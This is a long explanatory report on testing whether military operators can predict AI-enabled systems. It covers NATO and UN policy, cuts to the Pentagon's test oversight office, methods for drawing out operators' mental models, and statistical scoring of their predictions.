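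In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under these principles, AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, and members will test them within explicit, well-defined uses. Defining the use in advance would help testers choose fair cases for checking whether operators can predict what a system will do. The principles leave the choice of test to each member and to NATO's own bodies.

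The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A draft from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Someone who can't foresee roughly what a weapon will do can hardly exercise that judgement. Testing operators' predictions could therefore help a state show that it was meeting such a requirement, even if the agreement did not mention prediction. Because the group works by consensus, any participating state can block a proposal, so detailed rules on testing are harder to agree on than a general phrase.

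### Who checks that the tests take place?

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, largely because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services still run most operational tests. The director's office approves the test plans of programmes on its oversight list, assesses the results and reports them to Congress.

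In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The order removed roughly half of the government posts, though press accounts differ on the earlier staff numbers. Hegseth argued that the office was doing redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

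The office's oversight list has since fallen from 265 programmes to 173, a drop of 35 per cent. The remaining 46 people have almost four programmes each, even if all of them work only on oversight. These totals don't show how many of the 92 programmes no longer on the list use AI.

A programme that leaves the list must still follow the manual, and its service still has to test it. For systems on the list, the director reviews and approves any exception to the manual's procedures, so a service that wanted to skip the evaluation of users' predictions would have to persuade an independent office. The manual doesn't require this approval once a system has left the list.

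Outsiders also have a harder time finding out what testers discover, because the Pentagon has removed the office's public reports. No public test report appears to contain a measured result on how well operators predicted an AI-enabled system. Programmes may have measured this without publishing the results, and there are good reasons to classify many of them, since information about a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. But this means outsiders can't tell whether a programme got an excellent result or never ran the test.

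The other public evidence suggests that such tests are not yet routine. In 2023 the National Academies listed human-systems integration and the training of AI testers among the Air Force's shortcomings in testing AI. Singh and Szajnfarber say in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) that testing has focused on the technical product's performance and reliability, not on its integration with operators. Both assessments are general, and neither counts how many programmes tested operators' predictions. The manual was less than a year old when Singh and Szajnfarber gave their talk, and a weapon programme can take years to reach operational testing.

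In a related review, GAO compared Pentagon testing policies and the documents of selected weapon programmes with four practices of leading companies, which include involving testers early and getting feedback from users repeatedly. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices. The policies that cover most weapons spending largely did not, and neither did the selected programmes' acquisition and test strategies.

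The auditors made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejection came from the Navy, which would not require its testers to write agreements on how they would get continuing feedback from users. It planned instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to join their test planning groups.

Feedback from users does not by itself show that they understand a system. The experiment by Schuff and colleagues suggests that sailors might feel comfortable with a system whose behaviour they predict badly. Still, if a programme's staff meet users only at the end, they have few chances to discover what those users misunderstand.

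### Is there time for these tests?

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats slow procedures as a danger in themselves. It calls for the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The manual is not a statute, so the board could in principle waive its clauses on prediction for a particular system, but it could not waive the laws that require operational testing of major weapons.

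New organisations are also appearing quickly. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon has a serious case for fielding systems quickly. It argues in its new targeting doctrine that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. A unit that waits a year for a better drone defence has to fight with the old one in the meantime, and nobody records the resulting deaths as a failure of testing. According to GAO, weapon programmes have blamed some of their delays on problems that emerged during testing. Crews can also learn things about a system from early fielding that they can't learn on a test range.

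Critics of the cuts reply that a flaw does more harm when a crew discovers it in combat than when testers find it first. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller test office might be unable to oversee important programmes adequately. The service that wants a weapon also has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to judge test results generously, especially when there is no pass mark.

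The Patriot case partly supports the critics, because operational tests had revealed part of the problem before the 2003 war. But the Army did not act on the warning, even though the director's office had existed for 20 years. Independent oversight therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the problems a test reveals, but it makes the results harder to hide if someone outside the service sees them.

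Fielding a system faster doesn't always require testing it less. GAO found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly partly because they test repeatedly. Problems are usually cheaper to fix when they are found early. The comparison with companies is imperfect because few commercial products face an enemy trying to make them fail, but it should hold for ordinary sources of confusion, such as a button that does the opposite of what users expect.

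Some safety rules may also slow testing without much benefit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends broadening test safety policies to suit AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because the risk to human lives differs from that of crewed systems. If an uncrewed aircraft crashes on an empty range, for example, the aircraft is lost but no pilot dies. CNAS also warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations. Faster testing would not solve that problem if the tests still measured only the machine.

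A basic test of whether operators can predict how a recogniser will label images need not take long. If 20 operators each predicted its output for 60 recorded images, at a minute per image, the test would take 20 hours of their time, and testers could run all the sessions in one day. Testers could check the predictions by running the images through the software. Urgency is therefore a weak reason to skip a test of this size.

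It is stronger for the minesweeper, whose behaviour may depend on hours of currents, murky water and earlier decisions. Sixty cases at six hours each would take 360 hours at sea, not counting the time needed to question operators. Testers could save time with a simulator if they already had one that reproduced the vehicle's failures. Otherwise, a commander who needs the vehicle this month may have to accept a much smaller test and use the vehicle only in the waters the test covered.

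## How do testers find out what operators believe about a system?

Testers can't see an operator's mental model, so they infer it from what the operator says, draws and does. A wrong prediction shows that the mental model is wrong but not how. For example, an operator who wrongly expects an autonomous minesweeper to slow down in murky water may think that it measures the water's clarity, or that someone ashore is watching and will adjust its speed. Correcting one of these beliefs wouldn't correct the other.

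In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) review the methods psychologists use to draw out mental models. They conclude that people may not be able to say everything they understand about a system, or say it well, but can describe a good deal if a task guides them through it.

### Asking how the system works

The simplest method is a knowledge test, a set of written questions about the system. In the school-bus case, one question might be whether the classifier can return "I don't know". Testers usually report the share of correct answers, but they also need the results for each question, because an operator who gets 19 out of 20 right may have missed the one that matters. Guessing inflates the score. If every question has four options, someone who knows nothing has a 25 per cent chance of getting a single question right, but less than a 2 per cent chance of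 getting at least four out of five. A question can also act as a hint, since an operator may not have considered whether the classifier can return "I don't know" until she reads the question.

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) reports on a course in which 13 trainees answered one question before and one after each of six modules on using AI. The researchers raised this to five questions for the next course to make the analysis more robust. They also gave a longer test of AI literacy, but only three of the 13 trainees took it at the end because of a scheduling mishap. Five Marines took it once for comparison. Even a well-run test of this kind measures knowledge of AI in general, so an operator could do well on it without knowing that her own recogniser misses trucks in snow.

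In a structured interview, the tester asks every operator the same open questions and follows up on their answers. Hoffman and colleagues suggest doing this just after a task, and asking, for example, what the system's main steps are and when it might give a wrong answer. Testers record the interviews, mark each belief in the transcripts, and count how many operators hold each belief, true or false. The results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. For example, "Does it slow down in murky water?" invites a yes, so a skilled interviewer would instead ask "What does it do when the water changes?" and let the operator supply the answer.

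The people marking the transcripts may also disagree about what an operator meant. Testers can have two people mark some of the same transcripts and measure their agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of beliefs both people marked divided by the number marked by at least one of them. If one person marks nine beliefs, the other marks ten, and eight are the same, the index is 8/11, or 73 per cent.

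Testers can ask operators to think aloud, which means saying what is going through their minds while they use the system. Testers record the speech and the screen, then mark the transcript as they would an interview. This can catch beliefs that operators would never think to mention afterwards, such as a muttered "it'll tell me if it isn't sure", but it produces a lot of material to transcribe and analyse. Talking may also interfere with the task, and operators are likely to fall silent when they are busiest, which may be when their beliefs matter most. Crews that have to use the radio will struggle to think aloud at all.

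Testers can also ask operators to draw how the system works, with boxes for its parts and arrows for what passes between them. To score a drawing, testers break it into separate statements and compare them with an expert's. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A driver whose drawing includes four of the six would score 67 per cent for completeness. If she also drew four false connections, only half of her statements would be right, but the completeness score would not show this. Neither figure shows whether an omission is trivial or dangerous. The method also favours people who draw well and assumes that the expert is right.

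Finally, testers can ask an operator to explain a decision she has already made. The tester replays a recording, stops it at the moment she accepted the label "military truck", and asks what she took the label to mean. The tester notes her answer and the time of the decision so that others can check the answer against the system's log. If she says the classifier was sure, but the log shows a score of 0.36, the tester has found a false belief. Her answer may not match what she believed at the time, though, because people who know how an event turned out tend to remember having expected it, and someone whose decision is under review has a motive to find a good reason for it.

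When time is short, testers can ask operators to criticise an explanation of the system. In a method called ShadowBox Lite, the user reads a proposed explanation, lists what is right and wrong with it, and then compares the list with an expert's. Testers can also plant errors in an explanation and see whether operators find them. Some operators will miss an error because they explain away evidence that contradicts their oversimplified picture of the system. Psychologists call this kind of argument a "knowledge shield". For example, an operator who sees an image recogniser mislabel a bus might blame a dirty lens and go on believing that it can recognise buses.

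These methods can change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Explaining something helps people learn it, so an operator who has just spent an hour explaining the recogniser may do better in the next trial than her colleagues will in the field. Testers can get round this by questioning only some of the operators. Hoffman and colleagues consider 10 to 12 representative participants enough. A group of 12 will probably reveal a common misconception but may easily miss a rare one. The chance that at least one of the 12 holds a particular false belief is 93 per cent (1 − 0.8¹²) if one operator in five holds it, but only 46 per cent if one in 20 does.

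### Mapping where the system works

To test boundary awareness, testers map the conditions in which the system works, ask operators for the same map and compare the two.

The CDAO's guidance uses the example of a helicopter whose threat recogniser does poorly over forest. Suppose that the mission requires the recogniser to detect at least 85 per cent of threats, and that trials give these invented detection rates:

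| Terrain | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 96% | 93% | 70% |
| Farmland | 94% | 90% | 65% |
| Forest | 75% | 60% | 40% |

The recogniser is good enough in four of the nine combinations, over desert and farmland in clear weather or rain. Pilot A thinks it works over desert in any weather, and over farmland and forest in clear weather. She is right about six of the nine combinations. She makes two dangerous errors by thinking it works over desert in fog and over forest in clear weather, and one cautious error by thinking it fails over farmland in rain.

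Pilot B trusts the recogniser only over desert in clear weather. He also gets six out of nine, but all three of his errors are cautious. Testers should therefore report wrongful trust and wrongful distrust separately. Pilot A wrongly trusts the recogniser in two of the five combinations where it fails (40 per cent), and Pilot B in none. Pilot A wrongly distrusts it in one of the four where it works (25 per cent), and Pilot B in three (75 per cent). Cautious errors matter too, because Pilot B will search by eye, or take a longer route, when he doesn't need to.

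Some of the nine combinations matter more than others. If a unit does 30 per cent of its flying over forest in clear weather and 2 per cent over desert in fog, Pilot A will trust the recogniser wrongly for 32 per cent of her time in the air. If she moves to a unit that never flies over forest but still does 2 per cent of its flying over desert in fog, the figure falls to 2 per cent, though her beliefs haven't changed.

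The way testers ask affects the answer. A pilot who sees a blank grid with a row marked "forest" learns that terrain matters, which may be something she didn't know. It is better to ask her first where she would not rely on the recogniser, and then show her the grid. She should also be able to answer "don't know", because a pilot who is aware of her uncertainty can check by looking out of the window. The grid above covers only missed threats. If the recogniser also raises false alarms over farmland, testers need a second grid for those, because a pilot should respond differently to each kind of failure.

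### When testers don't know the boundary either

The testers' own map is an estimate. Suppose the 75 per cent for forest in clear weather came from 20 trials, in which the recogniser detected 15 threats. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent, so the true rate could be above the required 85. If the 90 per cent for farmland in rain also came from 20 trials, its interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the true rate could be below 85. Testers therefore can't justify marking a pilot wrong about whether the recogniser meets the requirement in either condition.

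Testers could leave both combinations out and say that Pilot A was right about six of the remaining seven, with one dangerous error. Or they could give a range for the whole grid, saying that she was right about six to eight combinations and made one or two dangerous errors. More trials would narrow the range. With 200 trials and the same 75 per cent, the interval for forest in clear weather would be about 69 to 81 per cent, and testers could count her belief as an error. Until they have run more trials, "uncertain" is the best answer a pilot can give, and the scoring should reward it.

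More trials won't help if testers have divided the test conditions into the wrong categories. The recogniser might do well over bare trees in winter and badly over the same forest in leaf, so a single figure for "forest" would describe neither. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, frequent changes to a system also make it harder to generalise from a particular test. These changes can leave both testers and operators with an outdated understanding of where the system works well.

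The boundary can also depend on how people and machine share the work. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated several ways of dividing a task in which the risk came from improvised bombs. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of bombs the same greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others. Map size seems unimportant, so a tester could easily leave it out of a grid of test conditions.

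Experienced operators may know about failures that the testers have not found. If a pilot with hundreds of hours on the system says that it fails over rivers at sunset, and the testers have not tried it in those conditions, they should fly that trial rather than mark her answer wrong.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s. After a training exercise, a leader takes the unit through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better next time. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapts this debrief into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), in which a person reviews an AI's decisions.

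Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) set out a procedure in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. A facilitator explains the rules and the AI's objective. Before a decision, the facilitator asks the assessor what should happen next. The assessor watches, says what happened and why, notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and then sees the AI's explanation. She says whether she would let the AI make such a decision on her behalf and what she would change. They repeat this for further decisions, and at the end she reviews what she has learned. This gives testers a record of what she believed at each stage. To test her mental model, though, the facilitator should ask what the AI *will* do, because "should" can also mean what the assessor would like it to do.

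In their first study, 11 students who knew strategy games but had taken no AI classes watched an AI play a simplified version of StarCraft II. Each spent up to two hours with a researcher, thinking aloud and reviewing every third decision. Many said the structure kept their thinking organised. The researchers also graded the students' comments on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of learning. All 11 reached level five, which involves making and justifying a judgement, at least once. But the study had no comparison group, and a student can justify a judgement of an AI well and still be wrong.

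In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled experiment with the same game. They assigned 65 people by coin toss, 33 to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. All had played strategy games for at least ten hours and none had taken a class in AI. The game paused at two decisions, and everyone predicted the AI's move, watched it and then searched a diagram of the AI's reasoning for faults. The AAR/AI group also had to say why the AI had acted as it did and what they would change, and finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

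The diagrams contained ten faults. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type in the next round, but the opponent had only one building that could make them, and each building makes one per round. For each fault, participants earned up to one point for locating it and up to one for describing it. Two researchers independently scored the same fifth of the answers, with 80.6 per cent agreement on the Jaccard index, then divided the rest between them.

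People using AAR/AI reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. On average, they found 23 per cent of the ten faults (recall), compared with 8 per cent, and 18 per cent of their reports were real faults (precision), compared with 12 per cent. The difference in recall was large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), while the difference in precision was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). AAR/AI users found about three times as many faults on average. The paper also gives a figure of about six times for their likelihood of finding any particular fault, but this is a ratio of odds.

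AAR/AI helped, but its users still missed more than three-quarters of the faults, even though they had a tutorial of at least half an hour and the researchers had exaggerated some faults to make them easier to notice. Most of what they reported was not a fault. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the extra questions, the labels that AAR/AI users could attach to problems, or the rule about finishing a row. It also doesn't show what predicting adds, because both groups made predictions.

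A military tester could use AAR/AI to find out what operators believe, but less evidence supports that use. The experiment scored people on finding faults in the AI, not on whether the procedure had captured their beliefs accurately. After-action methods are still developing, and *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes an "After-Action Explanation" to help people combine a system's separate explanations into an overall picture of how it makes decisions.

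### Why not just ask operators whether they understand?

One of the 11 students in the first AAR/AI study said the procedure had not helped, because their experience of strategy games had already made the AI's behaviour clear. The student may have been right, but people often overestimate how well they understand complicated things, a tendency known as the illusion of explanatory depth. In the best-known study, from 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. When the participants rated themselves again, their ratings fell.

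Operators' ratings of their own understanding depend partly on whether they have recently had to explain how the system works. A crew that fills in a questionnaire straight after a smooth demonstration will probably overrate its understanding. Testers can reduce this problem by asking for an explanation first, but they can then score the explanation instead of the rating.

Even a well-made questionnaire can measure how well users feel they understand a system rather than how well they actually do. Hoffman and colleagues developed one on how satisfied users are with an explanation, with items such as "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Its items agree well with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum), so they measure something consistently, but the researchers define it as the degree to which users *feel* they understand. When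 eight volunteers used the questionnaire to rate good and bad explanations, the good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference but not a statistically significant one in so small a group. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and mistakes, so the result doesn't show that users would notice an explanation that was fluent, detailed and wrong.

The CDAO judged in its 2024 guidance that existing questionnaires on mental models suit military testing poorly. This is probably partly because a questionnaire general enough for any system can't cover the details of a particular one, such as whether a classifier has an "unknown" label. More recent instruments don't obviously solve this problem. The AI literacy test that the Marines took covers AI in general, and the 2026 work by Schuff and colleagues measures how predictable a system feels. For now,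 testers will mostly have to write their own questions for each system and try them on a few operators first.

### Linking evidence from the same person and event

Different methods can give different answers about the same operator. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which people could run a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend using more than one method, which is a form of triangulation.

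Triangulation works much better when the evidence concerns the same person and the same event. Suppose 20 pilots fly over forest in clear weather. The flight records show that ten relied on the recogniser and did not search for threats by eye. In an anonymous survey afterwards, ten of the 20 say they distrust the recogniser over forest. If these are the ten who searched, the pilots acted on their beliefs, and the other ten need to learn about the recogniser's weakness over forest. If they are the ten who didn't search, they knew about the weakness and relied on the recogniser anyway. The totals are the same in both cases, so testers can't tell which is true unless they can match each answer to a flight.

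Testers can then interview pilots to find out why their answers and behaviour differ. One pilot who distrusted the recogniser but didn't search might say he was busy with the radio, in which case he may need a second crew member to keep watch. Another might say the trees hid everything from him anyway, and he may need a different route. More lessons about the recogniser wouldn't help either of them. They would help a pilot who says "it's fine over trees as long as it isn't raining", because the interviewer now knows which belief to correct.

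To link the flight record, survey and interview, testers can give each operator a code number and time all three by the same clock. They should let the operator finish the task before asking for a rating, and leave the interview until last, so that the questions don't influence the operator's behaviour. The survey and interview are not fully independent, because an operator who misremembers the flight may do so in both. The flight record doesn't depend on memory, but it can't show what the operator was thinking.

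## How are operators' predictions scored?

Testers can check each prediction against what the system does, so they don't need the expert judgment that a drawing or an interview requires. They need to choose the cases carefully, because an operator who knows very little about the system can score high if most of the cases are easy.

### Running a prediction task

Suppose a recogniser's operating envelope is daylight, clear air and ranges up to two kilometres. Testers collect 60 recorded scenes that the operators haven't seen. Twenty are well inside the envelope, such as a truck at 800 metres at noon. Twenty are near the edge, at about two kilometres or just before sunset, and 20 are beyond it, in fog or darkness. The testers run the recogniser on every scene beforehand and store its outputs. If the output varies from run to run, they need to run each scene several times, because it would be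 unfair to mark a prediction of "truck" wrong when the recogniser gives that label half the time.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. An operator who has watched the recogniser do well with tanks may assume that it does equally well with cars. If it doesn't, the test should include scenes with both, to catch this mistake.

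The operator sees the information she would have in the field, such as the image, the range and the weather, but not the recogniser's label. She writes down the label she expects and how likely she thinks her prediction is to be right, say 80 per cent. The testers show her the recogniser's label only after she has written down both.

Showing operators what the system did after each prediction also teaches them to predict it. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), 280 online workers predicted the behaviour of an AI that answers questions about images. Each worker trained on 50 images and was tested on another 50. Workers who got no feedback during training correctly predicted whether the AI would be right in 63 per cent of test cases, compared with 76 per cent for those who saw the result after each training image. Testers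 who want to know what operators already understand should therefore withhold all the answers until the end. If they also want to train the operators, they can reveal the answer after each prediction and then score predictions on a new set of cases.

It also helps to ask operators to explain their predictions, because people can predict well for the wrong reasons. Among the 1,250 participants in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), those whose mental model completely matched the algorithm predicted it with 97.5 per cent accuracy on average, but 8 per cent of all participants scored 80 per cent or more with a model that matched it poorly or not at all. The operator who thinks a recogniser looks for wheels could likewise score well with a wrong model. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants gave a prediction, a confidence rating from 0 to 6 and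 a written justification for each of eight examples, four of which the AI had classified as forged and four as authentic.

### What should the operator predict?

This kind of test comes largely from research on interpretability, or how well people can understand a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to compare explanations, but a military tester can use the same tasks to compare operators by giving different people the same system.

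Predicting the output is the most detailed test, but an operator can do well at it by identifying the vehicle herself and assuming that the recogniser will agree. If the recogniser is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator who identifies every vehicle correctly but knows nothing about the recogniser will score 90 per cent. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by choosing cases so that the model was right in half of them. Someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50 per cent.

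Operators can instead predict whether the system will be right, rather than its exact output. This is closer to their decision in the field about whether to rely on a label. But scores on the two tasks aren't comparable, because guessing is easier when there are only two answers. The AI that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used had 1,000 possible answers, and untrained workers predicted the exact one only 21 per cent of the time. Always giving the AI's most common answer to the question would have scored 31 per cent. With feedback, workers reached 51 per cent. Testers should compare every score with the best score possible from a simple rule that ignores the details of the case.

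A third method is to have the operator predict how changing one input will affect the output. For example, she sees a truck and the recogniser's label for it, then predicts the label for the same truck under netting. This shows whether she knows what the recogniser responds to. Hase and Bansal used this kind of test, in which the model's output stayed the same for about half of the altered inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the idea to a question-answering model by keeping the background text and replacing the question.

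The altered case has to be realistic. Hase and Bansal's software changed words in film reviews and produced phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write. The researchers still wanted to know how the model handled such inputs, but an operator has little reason to learn about inputs that never occur. Testers would do better to put real netting on the truck and photograph it again than to edit netting into the original picture.

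Some wrong predictions are nearly right. A route planner might choose between dozens of roads, and an operator who expects its second choice understands it better than one who expects a road it would never take. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) scored predictions of a game-playing AI's moves by their "loss in value" instead of marking them right or wrong. In the same study, participants who understood more of the concepts behind the AI's behaviour were no better at predicting its moves, so testers can't substitute a knowledge test for a prediction task.

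Testers also have to decide how to handle "don't know" answers. If an operator answers only 24 of the 60 cases and gets 23 right, her score of 96 per cent leaves out the 36 cases she didn't answer. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every case for a similar reason. An operator who has to answer can still express doubt by reporting low confidence.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose a recogniser is right on 180 of 200 scenes, and two operators predict whether it will succeed or fail on each one. Operator A always predicts success. Operator B predicts 30 failures, 14 of which are real.

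| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures foreseen | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Successes wrongly predicted as failures | 0 of 180 | 16 of 180 |
| Correct predictions | 180 of 200 (90%) | 178 of 200 (89%) |

A's raw accuracy is slightly higher, but A's 90 per cent is just the recogniser's own accuracy. If an upgrade raised that to 99 per cent, A's score would rise to match without A learning anything.

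The simplest remedy is to report two figures. The hit rate is the share of real failures that the operator predicted, which is 0 for A and 14/20, or 0.70, for B. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes that the operator predicted as failures, which is 0 for A and 16/180, or 0.089, for B.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines these rates into one measure. It assumes that each scene gives the operator some impression of how likely the recogniser is to fail. Her impressions vary, following one bell curve for real successes and another for real failures. She predicts a failure whenever her impression is stronger than some threshold. The measure d-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

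d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For B, d′ = 0.52 − (−1.35), or about 1.87. A value of 0 would mean B could not tell failures from successes.

The formula doesn't work for A, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction, used for example in *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation*, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each type. A's rates then become 0.5/21 and 0.5/181, which gives a d-prime of about 0.8. This is misleading, because A gave the same answer to every scene. The score is above zero because there are nine times as many successes as failures. For an operator like A, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is safer, and gives 0 for A and 0.61 for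 B.

Cohen's kappa takes a different approach, by comparing the operator's accuracy with the accuracy that chance would produce:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Chance accuracy is the accuracy an operator would get by predicting failure just as often but in randomly chosen scenes. B predicts failure in 15 per cent of scenes, and failures actually occur in 10 per cent of scenes. Random picks would be right with probability 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.78. B's kappa is (0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.50. A's chance accuracy is 0.90, the same as A's actual accuracy, so A's kappa is 0.

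One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. If B's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, her kappa would be 0.61 in a test where half the scenes were failures, but 0.12 in a test where only 1 per cent were. Her d-prime would be 1.87 in both. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* says one of the main criticisms of kappa is that it can be low even when agreement is high, especially when one category is much more common than the other. Testers shouldn't use kappa to compare two crews unless both faced a similar share of failures.

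### Scoring confidence

An operator who is 55 per cent sure that the recogniser will succeed should probably check its label, whereas one who is 99 per cent sure probably won't. The measures above don't distinguish between these operators, because both count as having predicted success.

Testers score operators' predictions with the Brier score. For each case, they take the probability that the operator gave to success, subtract 1 if the system succeeded or 0 if it failed, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose an operator gives a recognition system a 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent chance of success in four scenes, and it succeeds in the first two and fails in the others. The squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the average is 0.125. An operator who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

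An operator can expect the lowest (best) Brier score if she reports the probability she actually believes. If she believes the chance of success is 70 per cent and says so, her expected score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, it is 0.30. The Brier score requires probabilities, and a rating of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6 isn't one, so testers who plan to use it should ask for percentages.

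In the 200-scene example, if A and B are both completely certain of every prediction, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.11. If B instead gives a 47 per cent chance of failure for the 30 scenes that worry her and a 4 per cent chance for the rest, close to the recogniser's actual failure rate in each group, her score improves to 0.066. Someone who knew only the recogniser's average accuracy, and gave a 10 per cent chance of failure for every scene, would score 0.09. B's knowledge of which scenes are risky therefore gives her a better score than this only if she also knows how far to trust her own predictions.

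### How many operators and how many cases?

Twelve operators who make 20 predictions each give 240 answers. If the answers were independent and 80 per cent were right, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But one operator's answers tend to resemble each other, so the true margin is probably wider. An operator who mistakenly thinks the recogniser works in fog will be wrong about every foggy scene, and testers learn little from the fifth such error.

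The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two answers from the same operator are than two answers from different operators. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each operator is always right or always wrong. With m answers per operator, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 240 answers then provide as much information as about 83 independent ones (240/2.9), and the margin of error grows from about 5 points to about 9. With only 12 operators, the margin should be a little wider still, because testers also have to estimate from those 12 how much operators differ.

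Giving each operator more cases would add little precision. If each of the 12 operators made 200 predictions instead of 20, the effective number of predictions would rise only from 83 to 115, and the margin would still be about 7 points. Testers could get the same margin from the original total of 240 predictions by having 24 operators make ten each. But operators may be harder to find than images, and ten cases are too few to show what a particular operator gets wrong.

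Answers about the same scene also resemble each other, because an odd scene can mislead everyone. Hase and Bansal allowed for both problems with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of the participants and test items and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. From 1,144 responses about film reviews, they estimated that participants predicted the model with 63 per cent accuracy before seeing explanations, with a margin of about 7 percentage points. Treating the responses as independent would have given a margin of about 3 points.

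### Testing rare failures

If a recogniser fails in 1 per cent of scenes, a random sample of 60 scenes has a 55 per cent chance of containing no failures (0.99⁶⁰). Testers would learn nothing from such a sample about whether operators can foresee failures. They have to include failures on purpose, at a far higher rate than operators would meet in the field. Simulation, which the Department of Defense's manual requires, could supply some of them.

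Testers then have to correct for the extra failures. Suppose an operator takes a test with 30 failures and 30 successes and correctly predicts 21 of the failures and 27 of the successes. Her accuracy in the test is 80 per cent. In the field, where 1 per cent of scenes are failures, it would be 0.01 × 70 + 0.99 × 90, or 89.8 per cent. Her warnings of failure, however, would be less reliable in the field. In the test, 21 of her 24 warnings were correct. In 10,000 field scenes, she would correctly predict 70 of the 100 failures but also raise 990 false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of her warnings would be correct.

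Reweighting can also hide poor predictions of rare but dangerous failures. Suppose half of the 30 failures in the test involved fog and half involved unfamiliar vehicles such as buses, and she foresaw 14 of the 15 in fog but only 7 of the 15 with unfamiliar vehicles. If fog causes 90 per cent of failures in the field, her reweighted hit rate is 89 per cent, even though she missed more than half of the failures that could lead to an attack on a school bus. Testers should report the hit rate for each dangerous type of failure as well as the reweighted average.

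Operators who know or notice that half the scenes in a test are failures will probably predict failure more readily than they would in the field, which raises both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. In signal detection terms, their threshold for predicting failure drops while d-prime should stay about the same. Hase and Bansal made sure that their participants understood how they had balanced the cases, which is fair to the participants but gives them different expectations from a crew on patrol. Testers could check for this shift in threshold by running a second session in which nearly all the scenes are successes and seeing whether the false-alarm rate falls.

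### Setting a pass mark

The Pentagon's manual does not set a pass mark, but it requires testers to evaluate the consequences of a system's errors, and that evaluation can be a starting point for setting one.

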